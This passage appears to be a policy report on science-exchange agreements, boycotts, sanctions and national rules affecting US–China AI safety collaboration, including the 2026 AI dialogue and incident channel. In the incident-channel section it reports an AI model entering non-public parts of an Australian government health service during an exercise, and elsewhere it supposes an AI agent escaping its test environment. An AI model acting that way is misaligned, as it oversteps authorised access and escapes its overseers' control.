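US immigration law was an obstacle to the first agreement because it required fingerprints from most temporary visitors, which Soviet officials considered an insult. In 1957 Congress let the State Department waive the requirement. On 27 January 1958 William Lacy, President Eisenhower's assistant for East–West exchanges, and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador, signed the agreement, which covered films, exhibitions, students and scientists. It provided for 20 graduate students from each country in the first year and 30 in the second. The governments renewed it every few years with a new programme of visits.

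The US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed their own agreement in 1959, which set quotas for visits by individual researchers. The American academy is a private body, but it depended on the government for visas and much of the money.

Between 1972 and 1974, when relations improved, the United States and the Soviet Union signed eleven agreements on particular fields. The 1972 agreements covered the environment, health, space, and science and technology in general. Agreements on agriculture, the oceans, transportation and atomic energy followed in 1973, and agreements on energy, housing and artificial hearts in 1974. Under the space agreement, American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975.

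Critics in Washington thought the Soviet side learned more from these programmes than it taught. The Corson panel found some support for this in 1982.

### Afghanistan and the Sakharov moratorium

On 4 January 1980 President Carter responded to the invasion of Afghanistan by deferring most of the cultural and economic exchanges then under discussion. The general agreement descended from Lacy–Zarubin had expired a few days earlier, and the United States did not renew it. The eleven agreements stayed in force, but officials cancelled high-level meetings and kept most of the remaining work small. By rough estimates, activity under them had fallen to about a quarter of its 1979 level by 1982, mostly without any change to the agreements themselves.

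On 22 January 1980 the Soviet government sent Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and human-rights campaigner, into internal exile in the closed city of Gorky. The American academy had elected him a foreign member in 1973. That year its president, Philip Handler, warned the Soviet academy that further harassment of Sakharov would make cooperation very difficult. In February 1980 the American academy's council suspended joint seminars and workshops for six months, and later extended the moratorium. Visits by individual scientists continued.

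Scientists started the moratorium, not the government, so an exchange programme can lose the support of either group in either country. Supporters argued that the Soviet academy cared about its standing abroad and would notice. Opponents replied that a boycott hurt Soviet researchers who had no say in Sakharov's treatment. Sakharov stayed in Gorky until December 1986, so the moratorium did not bring a quick release. But the Soviet academy never expelled him, and foreign pressure may have been one reason.

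The American academy opened new talks on security while it was refusing to hold ordinary scientific workshops. In 1980 it set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, whose members began meeting Soviet counterparts in 1981 to discuss nuclear weapons and how to avoid war.

### Poland and the agreements that lapsed

Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, and President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible. On 29 December he announced that the United States would not renew exchange agreements that were about to expire, including those on energy and on science and technology, and would review the rest. The agreements on space, energy, and science and technology ended in 1982.

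On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Reagan refused to renew the transportation agreement and broke off talks on a new cultural agreement. By then, four of the eleven agreements had ended within two years. The others, including those on health and the environment, continued with fewer visits.

Reagan changed course in June 1984, when he told a conference on exchanges that he wanted to revive the agreements that had survived. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev approved a new general agreement, but replacing the lapsed science agreements took longer.

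| Agreement | What happened in the crises | Return |
|---|---|---|
| General exchanges (1958) | Expired at the end of 1979 | New agreement, November 1985 |
| The two academies (1959) | Joint seminars suspended in 1980 | New agreement, 1986 |
| Space (1972) | Lapsed in 1982 | New agreement, April 1987 |
| Science and technology (1972) | Lapsed in 1982 | Basic science agreement, January 1989 |
| Health and environment (1972) | Continued with less activity | Never lapsed |

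### Why some agreements survived

The wording of the agreements explains part of the difference. The environment agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one government gave notice. The space and general science agreements expired unless both governments agreed to extend them, so Reagan could end them by withholding his consent.

An agreement's subject also affected whether it survived. American officials found it easier to defend work on cancer or air pollution, which had obvious benefits at home and taught the Soviet military little. Energy and general science were harder to defend because they involved industrial technology. The space agreement was an obvious one to give up because the two governments had used it to advertise their friendship. A subject's value to safety did not protect it. Joint work on transportation safety ended because an airliner had been shot down,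 even though the shootdown might have made that work seem more useful.

Narrow safety arrangements did better. In 1979 NASA and the Soviet merchant marine ministry, with Canada and France, agreed to build Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system that would detect distress signals from ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982, a few weeks after the space agreement lapsed, and that September the system helped rescuers find survivors of a plane crash in Canada. Cospas-Sarsat had its own agreement, so it survived the lapse of the general one. Each country also built its own equipment to a common signal standard, so each learned little about the others' technology.

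Military channels also survived. The two navies kept a 1972 agreement on avoiding dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and in July 1984, less than a year after the airliner was shot down, the governments agreed to add fax transmission to the hotline they had set up in 1963. These arrangements are the most encouraging precedents for an AI warning system. They dealt with one urgent danger and required little of either side beyond prompt, accurate messages. Joint research on making AI models safe is more like the general science agreement.

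### The US–China science agreement

President Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, a month after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It gave government agencies a framework for joint projects in fields such as agriculture, health and earthquake research. The two governments generally renewed it every five years, including in 2018, when relations were already deteriorating.

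The agreement offered individual scientists little protection. Both the Wolf Amendment and Proclamation 10043 took effect while it was in force.

In 2023 Republicans in the House of Representatives urged the Biden administration to let the US–China Science and Technology Agreement expire, arguing that China used joint research to strengthen its military. More than 1,000 American academics signed a letter defending the agreement. The administration extended it for six months in August 2023 and for another six in February 2024, so agencies could not count on it when planning multi-year work. It lapsed on 27 August 2024.

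Universities could still work with Chinese partners after that date, because private research had never needed the agreement. Government laboratories had more to lose, including the agreement's standard terms on intellectual property and data exchange. The episode suggests that the absence of such an agreement does not make collaboration illegal, but makes agencies and cautious universities less willing to start it.

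On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed the agreement for five years, backdated to August. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and adds protections for researchers' safety and for access to data. The State Department said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies. The White House's 2024 list of those technologies includes AI, and specifically tools for improving AI safety. If the State Department follows that list, the main science agreement between the two countries excludes AI safety research.

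### The AI dialogue of 2026

Washington and Beijing have handled AI in separate talks. The Biden administration held only one official meeting with China on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a new commitment to a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The governments worked out the details in trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, set up the dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and held a first session.

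Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed it at the White House that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which they announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it AI.

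The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and repeated that the UN should have the central role. This disagreement need not stop officials from passing on a warning, but it leaves little common ground for a wider agreement.

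### The incident channel

In September, the White House did not say what would count as an incident, and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 17 November, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

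In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese government service, whether Washington had to report it would depend on the threshold chosen. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion would qualify under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

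Triolo also points out that before either government could report serious incidents, it would need rules requiring its own AI companies to disclose them, and then technical staff to judge them. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks. That could be difficult in the first hours, when an escaped agent and a state-sponsored hacker may look much the same to the victim. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

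### What followed in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. China's public summary of the planned talks did not mention testing. Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

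Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action. VOA notes that no written statement released after the meeting included this agreement. The agreement rests on one official's description, so a later government could easily reinterpret or deny it.

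By the end of November, neither government appears to have announced that the promised dialogue session had taken place. Officials may have met privately, or counted the leaders' conversation as the session. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

### Legal form and who could end it

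The governments have published parallel statements but no signed agreement. The statements match closely enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording, but they use different names for the dialogue and contain no terms on duration or notice. They look like political commitments, which either country could abandon without breaking international law. Since 2023, US law has required reports to Congress on significant non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements, so the State Department may have to report a signed document if one exists.

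China has suspended talks of this kind before. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drug trafficking. It suspended the climate talks even though climate change threatens both countries and the talks had nothing to do with Taiwan. They resumed about three months later.

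The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. The tariff truce runs until January 2027, and its future appears to depend on a meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He may stop meeting, and the dialogue would lose the officials who run it. But both governments care a great deal about trade, so the dialogue may get more attention than it would under their science ministries. Triolo thinks the incident channel could remain useful when tension is high if the two sides protect the sensitive information they pass through it.

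### Whether participants get an exemption

Neither statement exempts anyone from export controls, sanctions or visa rules. An engineer from an American AI company who joined the dialogue would have official approval, which should remove any Logan Act problem, but he could still need a license to describe his company's unpublished methods to Chinese officials.

Officials face fewer legal restrictions than researchers do. The EAR contain an exception for exports by US agencies for official use or for lawful government programmes with other countries, which could cover a technical warning to a Chinese ministry. OFAC's sanctions programmes usually permit the official business of the US government. Chinese officials travelling on government business normally use diplomatic visas, which Proclamation 10043 does not cover.

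In the running example, the American researcher has learned that an AI agent escaped from its test environment. She could tell the Commerce Department, which could alert Beijing, which could warn her colleague. This would be the safest legal route for details she cannot publish. But officials at either end might delay the warning or remove the part her colleague needs, and she might never find out whether it reached him. American officials probably could not send the restricted details straight to his institute either, because exceptions in the EAR generally do not apply to organisations on the Entity List.

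## Exclusions imposed by scientific bodies themselves

Scientific bodies can end contact without an order from any government. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended seminars with Soviet scientists in 1980 over the treatment of Andrei Sakharov. After the First World War, the Allied academies went much further and kept Germans out of most international congresses for seven years, although no law forbade scientists to meet. More recently, two scientific organisations shut out Chinese researchers because they wrongly believed American law required it.

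### The boycott of German science

In October 1914, 93 German scholars and artists signed a manifesto denying that the German army had committed crimes in Belgium. The signers included the physicist Max Planck and the chemist Fritz Haber, who later led Germany's work on poison gas. Allied scientists had not forgiven the manifesto when the war ended. Their academies met in London in October 1918 and founded the International Research Council in Brussels in July 1919.

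The council's statutes excluded Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria but let neutral countries apply to join. The council then set up international unions for sciences such as astronomy, chemistry and mathematics, and required them to follow the same rule. A German astronomer could still write to a British one and read his papers, but could not attend the astronomical union's meetings or help set its standards. By one historian's count, about 60% of the international scientific congresses held between 1919 and 1925 took place without Germans.

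Scientists in neutral countries, especially the Netherlands, were the first to object. The Dutch astronomer Jacobus Kapteyn argued that the boycott continued the war by other means. In Britain the mathematician G. H. Hardy refused to attend the international congresses of mathematicians at Strasbourg in 1920 and Toronto in 1924 because neither admitted Germans. Albert Einstein, who had opposed the manifesto, was one of the few German scientists whom Allied colleagues were willing to invite. In 1923 he asked the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz not to invite him to the next Solvay Conference, a small meeting of leading physicists in Brussels, because other Germans could not come.

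In 1925 opponents of the boycott tried to remove the exclusion from the statutes and won a majority, but not the two-thirds they needed. That October, Germany and its former enemies agreed on the Locarno treaties, which settled Germany's western borders, and the boycott began to look out of date. The council dropped the exclusion at a special meeting in June 1926 and invited all four countries to join.

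Germany's academies refused the invitation, although the German Foreign Ministry wanted them to accept. They thought an invitation without any admission of wrong was not enough after seven years of exclusion, and many professors had come to see refusal as a matter of national honour. Germany had still not joined in 1931, when the council became the International Council of Scientific Unions.

Mathematicians found a way round the dispute in 1928, when the Italian organisers of their congress in Bologna invited Germans over the objections of the mathematical union's leaders. Some Germans urged their colleagues to stay away in return, but David Hilbert, the most famous German mathematician, led a delegation of 76.

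### What the break cost

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the damage that the war and the boycott did to research. The economists listed the world's university scientists from handbooks published in 1900 and 1914, then matched them to papers in leading journals and to the earlier papers these cited. As signs that knowledge was crossing borders, they looked at how often scientists cited recent work from other countries and how similar paper titles were between countries. To compare titles, they translated them into English and used software that groups related words.

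Both fell after 1914. Scientists cited less recent work from abroad, above all from the enemy side, and their titles grew less alike.

The economists then asked whether scientists who lost access to foreign work also produced less research themselves. Before the war, some fields in some countries had relied mainly on leading research from abroad, and others on research done at home. Suppose American chemists had built on German papers and American biologists on American ones. The war disrupted universities for both groups, but it cut only the chemists off from the work they relied on most. If the chemists' output fell more than the biologists', the loss of foreign research would be a likely cause.

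Scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents, which suggests that the loss reached technology as well. The best foreign work mattered most. Output fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on foreign papers in the most-cited 1% as among those who had relied on foreign papers in the top 3%.

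The study cannot show how much of this the boycott caused, because its comparison begins in 1914, five years earlier, and the war had already stopped the post and scattered laboratories. A boycott today would also leave most papers online for anyone to read. The results are better evidence about losing access to research altogether than about losing conferences. They would apply most directly to AI if leading laboratories in one country stopped publishing, or if a government blocked foreign papers.

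### Russian institutions after 2022

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, a Russian university, on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States did not sanction Skoltech until more than five months later. The International Mathematical Union moved that summer's congress, planned for St Petersburg, online.

In early March the Russian Union of Rectors published a statement supporting the war, signed by the heads of many universities. Like the German manifesto of 1914, it led to exclusions. The European University Association suspended 12 Russian members whose leaders had signed it. Several thousand Russian scientists had signed an open letter against the invasion, and critics of a general boycott pointed out that it would punish them too. The International Science Council, which descends from the body that excluded Germany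 in 1919, warned against isolating whole scientific communities.

Unlike the congresses of the 1920s, most organisations that broke off contact in 2022 did so with Russian institutions rather than with individual Russians. Large Western publishers stopped selling journals to Russian research organisations but kept accepting papers from Russian authors. Some journal editors went further, including those of the *Journal of Molecular Structure*, who stopped considering manuscripts from Russian institutions.

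CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, took longer to decide. Its Council is made up of delegates from member governments, so the decision was partly political, but no sanctions law required CERN to end its agreements with Russia. The Council let them expire in 2024.

| Link with CERN | What the Council did |
|---|---|
| Russia's observer status | Suspended it in March 2022 |
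| New projects with Russian institutes | Barred them from March 2022 |
| Agreement with Belarus | Let it end in June 2024 |
| Agreement with Russia | Let it end on 30 November 2024 |
| Agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research | Kept it, despite Ukrainian objections |

The Joint Institute is an international organisation in Dubna, north of Moscow. It has several member states, but Russia provides most of its money. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute, so some physicists in Russia could continue working with CERN. Scientists who found posts at institutes outside Russia could also stay on their experiments. Even so, CERN expected the end of its agreement with Russia to affect about 500 people.

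Physicists at CERN were disputing authorship long before the agreements ended. Each paper from its main experiments lists thousands of authors, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, some refused to be listed alongside Russian institutes. For about a year, the experiments posted their results online but did not publish them in journals. In 2023 they agreed to list the Russian scientists without naming their institutes.

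AI safety researchers could copy that arrangement and leave a Chinese university's name off a paper if a crisis made co-authorship with it embarrassing. This would work only while the objection came from other scientists. Omitting the name would not change the university's position under sanctions law or the NSF ban, and hiding the affiliation from a funding agency could be fraud.

### IEEE and Huawei, 2019

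IEEE, the engineers' association that had struggled with the Treasury over editing Iranian papers in 2003 and 2004, misjudged another American rule in 2019. That May, BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List. Within two weeks IEEE told its journal editors that they could no longer use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. Huawei employees already on editorial boards could keep their seats but not handle papers. Huawei's staff could still submit papers and attend conferences.

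IEEE worried that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei engineer for review might count as exporting technology to a listed company. But the EAR's allowance for manuscripts meant for publication already covered reviewers, including those at listed companies.

The restriction became public on 29 May. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, suspended its work with IEEE's Communications Society, and a Peking University professor resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals. IEEE had asked the Commerce Department how the listing affected publishing. On 2 June it announced that it had received an answer and that Huawei employees could review and edit again.

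The restriction lasted only a few days after it became public, mainly because IEEE could put its question to a single agency and get a quick reply. The American publishers who disputed OFAC's rules on Iran had waited more than a year. IEEE's lawyers might have avoided the episode by reading section 734.7 of the EAR more closely, but Huawei's listing was new and the penalties were severe.

### The NeurIPS handbook, 2026

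Seven years later, NeurIPS made a similar mistake. The foundation that runs the conference is a Californian non-profit, so it has to obey American sanctions even when the conference is held abroad. In a handbook for authors published on 23 March 2026, it said that sanctions barred it from providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it would refuse their papers.

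NeurIPS had applied sanctions before. According to UDN's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, which cites Caixin, the conference had usually dealt with such cases one at a time, after accepting a paper. The new rule applied to every author before review.

The handbook also linked to an OFAC search tool. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a commentary for people who work in AI, explains that the tool covers lists with very different legal effects. Besides the SDN List, it includes a list of companies that Washington links to the Chinese military, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. That list only stops Americans from trading the companies' publicly listed securities. An author who found Huawei in the tool could easily conclude that NeurIPS would reject the company's papers, although no sanction required this.

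Press reports added to the confusion. UDN, again citing Caixin, reported that Huawei and several other Chinese technology companies were on the SDN List, but they are on the list that restricts trade in securities. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that the linked database also included organisations on the BIS Entity List. The report is probably mistaken, because OFAC's tool searches only OFAC's own lists, though many of the companies are on both an OFAC list and the Entity List.

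| List | What it restricts | Papers under the March handbook | Papers under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List (OFAC) | Almost all dealings | Refused | Refused |
| Chinese military companies (OFAC) | Trade in their securities | Apparently refused | Accepted |
| Entity List (BIS) | Exports of controlled items | Reports differ | Accepted |

### Four days in March

Chinese scientific societies reacted within two days. On 25 March the CCF called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology*. The Chinese Association of Automation announced the next day that it would remove NeurIPS from its own list.

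On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large federation of scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the 2026 meeting and offered to support other conferences instead. It also announced that it would not count papers accepted there as representative work when scientists applied for its programmes. But national societies could still judge a paper's academic value for themselves.

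Some researchers outside China joined the protest. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced she would not review for NeurIPS. She did not work for a listed institution or hold the passport of a sanctioned country.

NeurIPS apologised on the day CAST announced its measures. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers for the link to a tool that covered far more than the law required, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal duties. It replaced the link and narrowed the rule to the SDN List.

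The boycott probably hastened the correction, because NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers as authors and unpaid reviewers. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* describes a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research centre. They traced the careers of 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference and found that about 4,100 worked in China, more than in the United States. But CAST acted too late to explain much of the change, and Western scientists also criticised NeurIPS. If the link was a plain mistake, as the organisers maintain, they had reason to fix it even without a boycott.

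### What the corrected rule still forbids

The narrower rule may also go further than the law. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* describes peer review, editing and publishing for anyone on the SDN List as "strictly prohibited", but OFAC's April 2004 ruling to IEEE exempted peer review and copy-editing, even for such authors. Later guidance may have narrowed that ruling, and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has decided whether peer review is a forbidden service. The same commentary reports that, in a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference could be lawful if, among other conditions, no money changed hands and they received no technical help.

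A cautious lawyer could reasonably tell a small foundation to avoid the risk, but NeurIPS presents that caution as a clear legal duty. Its page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should at least disclose whether they had asked OFAC for a waiver.

The rule still affects many institutions. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, reports that about 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN List. Skoltech is also on it. NeurIPS also turns away anyone it "reasonably believes" to be affiliated with a listed party, so a researcher with a second post at a listed university could have her paper refused even if she did the work elsewhere.

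IEEE received an answer from the Commerce Department in 2019, but OFAC appears to have issued no guidance after the NeurIPS dispute. The corrected NeurIPS rule depends on the foundation's own reading of the law, and new lawyers could read the law more strictly.

### The December meeting

Three weeks after the apology, CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS papers, according to The Wire China. A Chinese scientist who had served NeurIPS as an area chair, a senior reviewing role, told the magazine that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

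Authors had until 4 May to register their papers, less than six weeks after the apology. They could submit without CAST's money, and universities or companies could pay for travel. A young researcher who needed the paper for a CAST programme had more reason to submit elsewhere.

NeurIPS appears to have published no figures by country for 2026, so nobody can yet say how many Chinese papers it lost. The baseline is the 2025 conference, whose main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals this year, which it called a significant increase, so overall interest in the conference has not collapsed. One of its tutorial chairs is a Peking University scientist, so the boycott did not remove every Chinese organiser.

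Attendance is harder to judge because the meeting does not open in Sydney until 6 December. After registering authors and clearing its waiting lists, NeurIPS offered the remaining places in Sydney and Atlanta to the public. Chinese absences could explain the spare places, but so could the price of a flight to Australia or the extra room that three sites provide. Even a final count of Chinese visitors would be hard to interpret, because they do not need an American visa to attend the main meeting in Sydney. That may bring some researchers back while CAST's measures keep others away.

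### If the two scientists submit a paper

In the running example, the American researcher and her colleague could now submit a joint paper on testing AI models to NeurIPS, because his institute is only on the Entity List. In the last week of March, he might have read the handbook and decided not to submit. He has less to gain from the paper than she does, since CAST will not count it. His institute may also prefer a Chinese conference.

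If OFAC moved the institute to the SDN List, NeurIPS would refuse the paper under its present rule. Other venues might refuse it too. NeurIPS describes its policy as consistent with those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, another large American publisher of computer science. American non-profits also run ICML and ICLR, the other leading machine learning conferences. A single listing could therefore shut an institute out of most of the field's main venues, although the Berman Amendment would still let its scientists post finished papers online for Americans to read.

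## Chinese and Russian rules on their own scientists

An exemption in US law protects only the American participants in an exchange. The Chinese and Russian governments decide what their own scientists may send abroad and who needs approval to travel or work with foreigners. China exempts some academic data from review, but it restricts technology exports and its leading AI researchers' travel. Russia requires some scientists to get its security service's approval for joint projects, and its courts have jailed physicists over material that their colleagues considered open.

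### China's espionage law

In April 2023 China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law for the first time since 2014. The new version, which took effect on 1 July, broadens the definition of spying and bans the transfer of any information related to national security, according to Inquirer's *China approves wide-ranging expansion of counter-espionage law*. A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* explains that even under the old rules, courts could punish someone for passing on a document with no secrecy stamp if they knew or should have known that it concerned national security or interests.

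The law applies only to people who obtain or provide such material illegally, so an ordinary joint paper is not espionage. But it has no exemption for research and doesn't precisely define "national security and interests". An American exporter can look up an item on the Commerce Control List, but the Chinese colleague in the running example has no such list for espionage, and a method for testing AI models could interest an army as well as a university.

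### Sending data out of China

China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to "important data", roughly data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. Officials compile catalogues of it for each region and industry. An organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends important data abroad. DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), lists penalties that include fines of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for the staff responsible. The government can also review any data activity that may affect national security, and its decision is final.

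In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, eased these rules. Article 3 of its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024) lets data from academic cooperation leave China without an assessment, a standard contract or certification if it contains no personal information or important data. Scientists do not have to declare data as important unless the authorities have told them that it is or have announced it publicly. According to Conventus Law, the CAC has since indicated that it will not penalise an organisation for failing to identify important data if no standards exist for its field and no authority has notified it.

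This exemption is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American fundamental-research exclusion, and it is more generous in one way, because it does not require the scientists to publish. The colleague could send his American partner a table of models' scores on a test of factual errors even if both wanted to keep it private. However, a ministry can shrink the exemption without amending it, by declaring a new category of data important. The exemption also lifts only the data-export review, so the espionage law and the controls on technology exports still apply.

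### Technology exports

China's Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies and researchers may not export, or may export only with a license. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, and in October 2026 it proposed extending the controls to AI models.

Like the EAR, these rules can apply to a conversation. The Chinese lawyers Song and Guan (2026) advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, oral communications or a portable device could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They specifically name AI researchers among the staff who should confirm the status of their material before they travel.

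China's Commerce Ministry exempted technology in the public domain and technology in basic scientific research from the controls on rare-earth technology it announced in October 2025. The Wassenaar lists contain similar exemptions. The ministry could include the same exemptions in controls on AI models, though one limited to basic research would miss most AI safety work, as the European exemption does.

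### Leaving China

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised, but not ordered, leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists the reported reasons as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff.

The advice later became a requirement for some people. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. Beijing had long imposed such limits on prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that officials choose whom to add based on how important they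 consider the person's work, regardless of rank or employer. In late September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the government has published no list or criteria. MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) attributes the measures to the Exit-Entry Administration, part of the Ministry of Public Security. Outsiders cannot tell how many people the measures cover, or whether an AI safety specialist would count as important enough.

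A separate, public decree has been in force since 15 September 2026. Article 4 lets the Commerce Ministry and other central authorities bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken the rules on exporting goods or technology and may have endangered industrial or technological security. The other exit bans in Article 4 last between six months and three years, but this one has no fixed term. Article 6, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), requires officials to explain a ban in writing and describe how to contest it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A scientist could therefore learn of a ban at the airport and never be told the reason.

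Song and Guan stress that the decree requires an actual violation, so officials may not use it against someone merely because of his job or employer. But this limit depends on the technology-export rules, which are hard to apply to unpublished research. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases (*The New Indian Express' China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security' (2026)*).

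### Beijing's reasons

The Chinese government says the decree responds to new challenges that have emerged as China opens up further (Shanghai Municipal Government (2026), *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration*). Song and Guan write that the aim is to balance openness and security rather than to restrict movement. Chinese experts similarly told China Daily that the 2024 data rules would support development and cross-border cooperation (Cao (2024), *New data rules boost digital economy*).

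The data rules support this account, since the CAC relaxed them. The travel limits support it less well, but the fear behind them is reasonable. Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion, and Beijing ordered the deal undone. American officials restrict deemed exports and screen visas because they also think know-how travels with people. But preventing leaks is a much weaker reason to stop a researcher from explaining how an accident happened.

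### The four items from the Chinese side

The colleague takes few risks under Chinese law by receiving information, and most of them arise when he sends something back.

| Item | Receiving it from the American | Sending her the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Little obstacle | Little obstacle once it is public |
| Unpublished test method | Little obstacle | No data review unless it contains personal or important data; possible license if the catalogue covers the technology |
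| Access to an unreleased model | His test questions leave China as data | Access to a Chinese model could count as a technology export |
| Warning of an incident | Little obstacle | Legal risk if the details concern national security |

Warnings are again the hardest item. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese scientist's institute and damaged other Chinese systems, the scientist would probably have to report it to the authorities under the Data Security Law, but could not assume he was free to tell an American as well. The 2024 provisions let people send personal information abroad in an emergency to protect life, health or property, but this exemption does not cover important data.

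American officials could not easily get the details directly from him either. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement body without approval. That covers the FBI and may also cover BIS, which has its own enforcement agents. If an unauthorised reply to either had serious consequences, his institute could be fined up to 5 million yuan.

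### Russian clearance for joint research

Russia requires more explicit permission. In 2019 its science ministry told institutes that at least two Russian scientists should attend any meeting with foreigners and report on it afterwards. Scientists ridiculed the instructions, and a new minister dropped them in 2020. In June 2025 President Putin signed a much stronger law that put the Federal Security Service (FSB) in charge of approving foreigners who take part in Russian research.

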